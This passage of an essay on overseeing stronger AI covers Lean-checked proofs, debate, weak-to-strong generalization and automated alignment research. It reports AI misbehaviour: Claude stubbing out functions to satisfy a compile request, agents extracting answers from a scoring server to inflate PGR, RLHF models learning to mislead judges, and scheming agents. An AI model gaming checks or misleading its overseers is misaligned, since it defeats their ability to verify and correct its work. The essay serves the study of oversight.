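Juba and Sudan later worked with Oded Goldreich on other goals. The slides for a talk, *Semantic Communication* (2009), give the example of a laptop that needs to print on an unfamiliar printer. The laptop can try different commands if it can detect whether the page has come out. *A theory of goal-oriented communication* calls this ability "sensing". A user who can sense progress towards her goal can reach it despite initial misunderstanding, and in certain settings sensing is necessary.

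The museum owner can feel whether the temperature is steady, so she could learn by trial and error how to ask an engineer to keep it steady. But if she misunderstood his advice about humidity, she could see no sign of the mistake in the first few years.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now check AI's work this way. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, and the person running it doesn't have to understand the argument.

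Without such a check, even the company that built a model can be wrong about the model's work. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten older problems, with Lean proofs of all ten. According to Quartz (2026), none of the proofs used "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

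In the next, much larger release, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing time on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

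OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

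Experts were slow to judge the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them notable, and that only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. The model could produce proofs faster than people could read them, so the principal's ability to check was again the limit for most of the manuscripts.

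### What a checked proof leaves open

A valid Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that her program sorts lists, and she specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof, because she left out the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. The check guarantees only that the program meets the requirement she wrote, so it doesn't guarantee any quality she left out.

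The method is useful because reading the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof. But people may also want something from the proof that the formal statement can't express. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who wanted to understand fluids better said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

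The manuscript and the Lean code also contain different proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). At one point the manuscript uses a published result to bound a term, while the Lean proof splits the term differently and doesn't use that result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. So the mismatch probably doesn't cast doubt on the answer, but a mathematician who learns from the manuscript is learning an argument that the computer hasn't checked.

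*Unit* (2026), a paper about another proof checker, proposes to make such comparisons easier by matching each lemma and definition in the formal proof with one in a detailed written proof. It doesn't claim that this matching can determine whether the two agree.

### An old program as the specification

Few software projects have a formal statement of what the program should do, but a rewrite can be checked against the old version. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, his program for running and building JavaScript software, from the language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, but Willison (2026), an independent developer, found evidence that Anthropic was shipping the Rust version inside its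 coding tool.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked for 11 days and added about a million lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read it all. Sumner read much of it side by side with the original, but he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These were written in a different language from the program, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, they checked what the program did against what it should do almost 1.4 million times. He merged the code only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

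Sumner also had two or more copies of Claude review each change. Each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers helped when he asked for all the code to compile and Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty ones. This satisfied the request as written, and tests alone might have missed it for a while. Sumner stopped it by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation.

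Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before and broke in the new version, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust's compiler removed a development check from the released program, along with a necessary step inside it. In another, Claude had left a placeholder in the code that cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. The old program defined the correct behavior in both cases, but the tests compared the two versions on only some of the possible inputs.

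The new version is also better than its specification in some respects. In one trial of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes, partly because of further work after the translation. Sumner wanted fewer crashes and leaks, and he had a compiler and other tools that could find them. But he is a knowledgeable principal who wrote the original program, and the specification that made the project possible had taken years to build.

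### Two experts and a judge

The museum owner has no old storeroom that does everything she wants, and nobody can write a formal statement of "keep my paintings safe". She could ask a second expert to criticise the first. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes to train AI systems this way. Two systems, each trained only to win, defend different answers to a question by taking turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

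Debate is meant to make each system expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole subject, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a point she can settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to a board game, where someone who can't evaluate a position can still watch two perfect players finish the game and see who wins. In theory, a judge with limited time who reads a single argument can decide problems in NP, those whose positive answers have short proofs. If she instead judges a debate between perfect players, she can decide any problem in PSPACE, as she can with interactive proofs.

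Irving and colleagues' case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that the judge gets the final, simple question right. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a computer program that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. With four, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The debaters could only reveal real pixels, so they could mislead the judge by selecting evidence but not by inventing it.

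The assumption about lies can fail. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", which came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Each step looks plausible to the judge, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake.

### Estimating instead of refuting

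*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of the smaller claims and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

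A simplified scoring rule shows why this helps. Suppose one of 100 steps is wrong, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right. The prover picks a step and says that the estimate is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. If it picks at random, its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. The prover can expect to gain only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is, and in that case it can't have hidden the flaw from itself.

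Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is stability: small errors in the estimated chance that each step is right must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs every one of 100 independent steps is unstable, because lowering the estimate for each step from 100 to 99 percent lowers the chance that they are all right to 37 percent. Long mathematical proofs are unstable in this way, but Lean can check them. True claims outside mathematics that are supported only by fragile arguments are harder, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest debater arguing for them can win.

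The theorem is about the best strategies in the game. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that people will judge the simplest claims correctly.

### What judges did with real debates

Several experiments have used reading tests, in which the debaters can see a long story and the judge can't. The judge has to choose between two answers to a question about the story.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered without help.

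| Study | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This supports the hope that competition favours the truth. But their system marked a quotation as verified if it appeared word for word in the story, so the judge had some evidence that no debater could fake. An unaided judge's accuracy was also close to chance, which left much room for improvement.

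*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. It also beat unaided judgement on reading tests where the judge could not see the text. On mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the comparison with unaided judgement gave mixed results. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

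These studies are old for AI research, and current models might judge better. Still, the difference between the tasks suggests that debate mainly passed information to a judge who lacked it. In mathematics the judge had the information but lacked the ability to reason from it, which is closer to the position of a weak principal with a strong agent.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the points. They measured how performance in four such games rises with a model's general ability, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which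 each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

| Game | Estimated success when the final system is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden villain in a group) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code (finding a deliberate flaw) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They come from small artificial games and a fitted model, so the exact numbers mean little for real work. But they count against the idea that a chain of slightly stronger overseers would solve the problem by itself, and they suggest that the kind of task matters a lot.

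### Persuasive errors and shared ones

Training an agent to satisfy a judge can make its mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after models were trained on human approval, people with limited time accepted their wrong answers more often. The rate rose by about 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The training raised *f*, as the stronger chemist could with his convincing errors.

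Newer models are also very persuasive outside laboratory reading tests. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study didn't measure whether the judges of a debate would reach the truth, so it doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues. But it suggests that a human critic would do poorly against an AI advocate. In an earlier study of political conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

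An AI opponent might be persuasive enough, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent it debates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of many models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If there were four options and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favour models that resemble themselves.

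Extra reviewers don't fix this. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 out of 100 mistakes, and 8 of those 10 are ones every available model would miss. A second reviewer may catch the other 2, but a thousand reviewers would still miss the same 8. In the Bun project, copies of the same model wrote the code and reviewed it. The tests and the Rust compiler were valuable partly because they didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

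### The question the debaters answer

The principal also has to choose the question for a debate. If the museum owner asks which of two climate systems meets her contract at the lower cost, humidity is irrelevant to the answer. If she asks which would better preserve her paintings, and one system controls humidity, its defender has a good reason to tell her why that matters. She could then learn about an omitted requirement that she didn't know to ask for. She might also learn that she was wrong to want the machinery in the storeroom.

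She would still have to decide whether the claim about humidity was true, perhaps by looking up a passage the debater cited from a conservation handbook. If the question depended on her own preferences, no handbook could settle it, and a debater trying to win would give whatever answer she found most persuasive.

If both systems left humidity uncontrolled, neither defender would gain by mentioning it. She could hear about it only if she let the debaters argue that both proposals were bad.

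## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Another approach is to train a stronger system on the museum owner's judgements, mistakes included, in the hope that it will work out what she was trying to judge and judge it better than she can. Debate, by contrast, is meant to improve her own judgement.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small language model in place of the human and a large one as the more capable agent. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the experiment's design and its measure of success.

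### The experiment

Burns and colleagues first trained the small model on a task with correct answers, which made it a useful but fallible supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. This copy's score is the ceiling, meant to represent the best the large model can do on the task.

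The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Because PGR is a share, it doesn't show how large the gap was. Scores of 89, 89.5 and 90 would also give 0.5. Calculating PGR requires knowing the correct answers.

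The researchers used 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, along with chess puzzles and reward modelling. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. Reward modelling meant predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

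| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | A chain of models, each labelling examples for a larger one |
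| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further pre-training on chatbot replies (0.1 to 0.2 higher) |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but none of the improvements worked on every task. The poor result on reward modelling matters most for a principal who can't fully judge the work, because developers use reward models to teach chatbots what people want. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work badly for models far more capable than people, unless researchers find better methods.

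### Why a student can beat its teacher

A model that has learned a lot in pre-training may need the labels only to find out which of the distinctions it already knows the supervisor wants it to make. Suppose the museum owner labels 100 old paintings according to whether damp has cracked them. She is right about 80, and her 20 mistakes follow no pattern. An experienced restorer who saw her labels would probably recognise that she was trying to identify damp damage, since nothing else he knows about paintings would match so many of the labels. He could then judge new paintings better than she can.

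But suppose she made the 20 mistakes because she thinks damp has cracked every dark painting. The rule "cracked by damp, or dark" would match all 100 labels. A restorer whose only task was to predict her labels should adopt that rule, even though he knows that damp has not cracked every dark painting.

Burns and colleagues' student models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and its student agrees with it 75 percent of the time, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes in at least 15 percent of cases. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and rewarding confidence helped mainly by reducing the copying further.

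Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervisors might get worse results than the small models did in the experiment. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas the large models had never learned to imitate small ones. Second, the pre-training text contained many human answers to similar questions, which may have made the large models' abilities easy to draw out. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text in the same way.

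The researchers ran a small test of the second problem with image models that had seen no classification labels in pre-training. They trained these models on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the models still did much better than AlexNet. This suggests that a student doesn't have to see people doing the task first, although recognising objects in photographs is not a superhuman ability.

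### A minimum gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must improve on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

The teacher's error and the student's error are each the average squared difference between that model's answers and the truth. The disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels.

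Suppose a painting in a damp room has 4 cracks after one year, 6 after two and 8 after three. The teacher's labels are bad estimates of these numbers. The student considers only straight lines and chooses the one closest to the teacher's labels.

| Year | True number of cracks | Teacher's label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The teacher's error is (4 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 3, and the disagreement is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2. The student's error is 1, which equals 3 − 2. The teacher's labels are 1 too high on average, and they zigzag around that average. The student can only fit a straight line, which can't reproduce the zigzag but can be 1 too high, so that part of the error remains. A more flexible student that could fit any three numbers would copy the labels exactly, and its error would also be 3.

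The theorem has three main conditions. The student must be able to represent the truth, as it can here because the true numbers lie on a line. It must find the best fit to the labels among all the functions it can represent. Those functions must also form a convex set, meaning that if the student can represent two functions, it can represent any weighted average of them. Charikar and colleagues note that the last condition holds when developers adjust only the final, linear layer of a network, as they often do.

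In the proof, the student's answers are the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher's labels, and the truth is another point in the same set. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the squared distance from the labels to the student's answers plus the squared distance from the student's answers to the truth.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and that see a limited number of examples, which adds error terms to the bound. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the gain was close to the disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, such as the owner's yes-or-no labels. When the functions the student can learn don't form a convex set, the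 bound in that paper has another error term, which shrinks as the student combines more models.

A principal can measure the disagreement without knowing the truth, but she can use it to find out how much better than her the student is only if the bound's conditions hold. She can't tell from the disagreement whether they do. Suppose the painting really had 6, 5 and 10 cracks, so that the teacher was right every time. The student would give the same answers as before and the disagreement would still be 2, but all of it would be the student's error.

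### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

The zigzag in the teacher's labels did no harm, so a teacher's own error is a poor guide to how good its student will be. Suppose another teacher estimates 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5 cracks, which is 1.5 too high every year. Its error is 2.25, lower than the first teacher's 3. But its labels lie on a straight line, so its student copies them exactly and also has an error of 2.25, while the first teacher's student has an error of only 1.

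Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that equally accurate teachers can produce students of different accuracy whenever the student's answers depend linearly on the labels. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are ones the student can represent.

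Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can always show which teacher to trust. They construct two cases in which the teachers' labels and the students' answers are the same in both, but the better teacher in one case is the worse teacher in the other. A limited number of correct answers can identify the better teacher. How many the principal needs depends on the ways in which the teachers would lead the student to different answers, not on how complicated the student is. These results don't cover training a whole language model, where the answers don't depend linearly on the labels.

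If language models also inherit the errors they can easily represent, an omitted requirement is a particularly bad error. Suppose the owner rates a hundred storerooms for safety but considers only their temperature, not their humidity. A language model can easily represent "steady temperature", which would match her ratings better than "safe for paintings". Training it to predict her ratings would therefore train it to ignore humidity too, even if its earlier training data included every conservation handbook.

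### What the student has to know already

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student's success depends on its pre-training. They took 154 saved stages from the pre-training of the language model Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and 317 from that of OLMo (7 billion), and trained a student from each stage on the labels of a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The students had to learn which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful.

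Students from the earliest stages failed to beat their supervisors. Those from later stages succeeded, and scores then levelled off. The researchers also tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could pick out the better reply from the pre-trained model's internal activity. In the harmlessness task with Pythia, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the students' success. This correlation fits the idea that labels draw out what the student has already learned, but it doesn't show that the clearer internal representation caused the success.

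Yao and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler learner that must find one direction in a high-dimensional space. If it starts from a random direction and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, it learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If pre-training has already brought it close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels brings it closer, up to a limit set by the bias in those labels.

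In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that the student, a two-layer network, knows from pre-training only a small region that contains the feature it needs, not the feature itself. They prove that it can find the feature from the weak model's outputs. The number of examples it needs depends on the number of dimensions in that region rather than in the whole space. Under further conditions, the student also keeps the other features it learned in pre-training, whereas ordinary training on correct answers can overwrite those that resemble the new one.

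In the simulation, the student came close to the target feature within 10,000 steps and kept the other feature intact. With ordinary training, it still hadn't learned the target fully after 20 million steps, and the neurons for the other feature had drifted towards the target. But the two methods also used different inputs, as the weak model labelled examples drawn mostly from the right region, so the simulation doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

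Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing the weak model because it learns the weak model's task and also keeps abilities that the weak model never had. Their theorem doesn't show that the student does better at that task, because the weak model's error limits how closely the student is guaranteed to match the target feature.

### When the gains disappear

A student can sometimes beat its teacher without pre-training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. Strength here means the number of neurons. The teacher has learned as well as its size allows. The student has infinitely many neurons and learns only from the teacher's labels.

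The student learns simple patterns before complicated ones. The teacher's errors are mostly in patterns near the limit of what it can represent. If the target is simpler than those patterns, the student learns the target before the errors, and researchers can stop training in between.

On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could then have a student with an error of about 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette prove that it can't fall below the square. They find smaller gains, or none, in several cases:

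- If training goes on too long, the student learns the teacher's errors too, and eventually it reproduces the teacher exactly.
- If it stops too early, the student hasn't learned the target.
- If the target combines simple and complicated patterns, the best time to stop for one may be wrong for the other, which can make the gain smaller than the square.
- If part of the target is too complicated for the teacher to represent, the labels contain almost no information about it, and the student can reduce the error by a constant factor at most.

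These results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, which the researchers support with simulations but have not proved. Yao and colleagues accept that students can succeed without pre-training in special settings like this one, and claim only that pre-training is central for language models.

Burns and colleagues saw the same effect of long training in real models. On reward modelling, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on language questions, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. A principal without them would have to guess when to stop.

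### Agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. The study used two small models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

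Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. The agents never saw the correct answers to the training or test questions, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison slightly favors the agents, which could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked, while the human researchers were tuning existing methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited attempts let the agents use the test questions for practice.

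Several of the agents' methods made more use of the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained student for its own answers in several ways, then combined them with the teacher's based on an estimate of when the teacher was likely to be wrong. Another reached 0.93, partly by favouring answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

The researchers then tested two of the methods on new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

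When the researchers adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, the model's score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used.

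### Vague instructions and an exact score

The agents did worse when Wen and colleagues told them how to work. A fixed sequence of steps (propose ideas, plan, write code, test it, run the full training, analyse the results) led them to commit to full experiments too soon. Without it, they first designed small tests of the assumption behind an idea. They also did much worse when given detailed research ideas in advance. These findings come from development logs, and the researchers did not confirm them at full scale.

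In a separate comparison, the agents did best when each had a different but vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Nine agents with no suggested direction soon settled on similar ideas and progressed more slowly, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

In these experiments the prescribed workflow was a design flaw. The researchers could drop it because they had a numerical score for the result. Because they had that score, the experiments can't show whether vague instructions would work as well for a principal without one.

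The agents also exploited the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions that differed only by chance, kept the one with the highest score and used it to train the next generation.

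Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Tests on harder or unfamiliar questions of the same kind didn't catch every trick, because the patterns the agents had found in the mathematics and coding data also held for those questions. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

A high PGR therefore doesn't prove that weak supervision worked. PGR is based on how well the student's answers match the correct ones, regardless of how the student arrived at them. A method could score 1 without using the teacher's labels, and only someone who looked at the method would notice. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, in far less time than inventing them would have taken. They expect such methods to become harder to understand if researchers reward agents only for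 results.

They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve against without gaming them. Their evidence comes from one problem, which Anthropic chose because it has a single objective measure of success. For problems without such a measure, someone would have to design one before agents could work this way.

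### Better than the labels

If the labels are the specification, a student that matched them perfectly would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. The student's gain over its supervisor comes entirely from departing from the labels where they are wrong. This contradicts the claim that work cannot be better than what the principal can specify. The student is like the robot that treats a person's orders as evidence of what she wants.

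The student disagrees with the labels where they are wrong because it already represents the target, or can learn the target more easily than the teacher's mistakes. A principal with a stronger agent may well benefit from this without understanding it. But in all these experiments the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see that the student had improved. The museum owner would see only that the student disagreed with her about, say, 20 of her 100 paintings.

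She could ask a conservator to examine those 20. Each label is a yes or a no, so either she or the student is right about each painting. If the student is right about 15, it makes 10 fewer mistakes than she does, and the conservator can establish this by examining only a fifth of the paintings. He would not find the mistakes she and the student share, because those would be among the other 80.

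## Handing alignment research to AI systems

A company that asks its AI agents how to make a superhuman AI system safe has no expert who can check their answers, because nobody has done it yet. A museum owner, by contrast, can ask a conservator to check her labels because conservators already know how damp damages paint.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a plan for handing alignment research to AI systems, based on proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. People and AI agents study the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the new agents join the work on the generation after that, and people hand over more of the research each time. The company developing the agents can't safely test the estimate by releasing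 them and watching what they do.

### The client who wanted seven red lines

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) thinks that people who hand alignment research to AI wouldn't know what they need, what to ask or whether their request makes sense. He compares them to the client in the comedy sketch "The Expert", who asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but she concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects a client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever they outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves, and he says that plans to make the AI a better expert do little about it.

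A principal first has to choose an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argues that managers with bad taste can't hire good designers because they can't recognise them. With AI, the principal chooses which behaviour to prompt or reward. If she can't tell expert writing about alignment from confident nonsense, she can't reliably reward the expert writing.

The principal may then misread the AI's answer. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is glad that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. But the model hasn't assessed the plan, so its answer is no evidence about the results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

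In both cases the client doesn't see that anything has gone wrong, so she can't correct the problem by trial and error. Most of the argument depends on this, because if she could tell that she had chosen badly or misunderstood, she could find another expert or ask again.

Better interfaces would help a little. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept accidentally retracting the landing gear while landing, because its lever looked just like the flap lever. Putting a small rubber wheel on the lever solved the problem, but the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. He therefore thinks the best remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject herself. Even partial knowledge should help. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake about the language model.

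Wentworth accepts that a well-meaning expert may ignore the incoherent parts of a request and do the right thing. He supports his claim that the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck with analogies and imagined cases. These make the problem plausible, but they can't show whether a client would gain more from being better informed or from having a better agent.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

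One commenter replied that the argument proves too much, because people outsource thinking all the time. They can do this because checking that work is right is often easier than doing it. In a review appended to the post, a reviewer, apparently the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, treats the same principle as the main hope for outsourcing. The reviewer argues that if the principle were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution, which doesn't seem to be how the world works.

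The reviewer only partly supports outsourcing alignment research to AI systems. Developers could train an AI system to explain its answers clearly, but they couldn't easily test whether it still did so honestly in alignment research, where they are amateurs. A reckless company might also ask its AI for a plan and follow it too confidently. The reviewer thinks a cautious company could get some benefit by moving one step at a time and using safeguards against superhuman deception, though nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards.

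A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another proposal for automating this research, rejects the principle itself, on the grounds that an AI system that searches for plans that look promising to a human reviewer will also find plans that fool her. Both sides could be right about different cases. A reviewer may find it easy to check an honest proposal and very hard to check one selected to convince her, just as the museum owner's lamp test stopped working once the chemist had lamps of his own.

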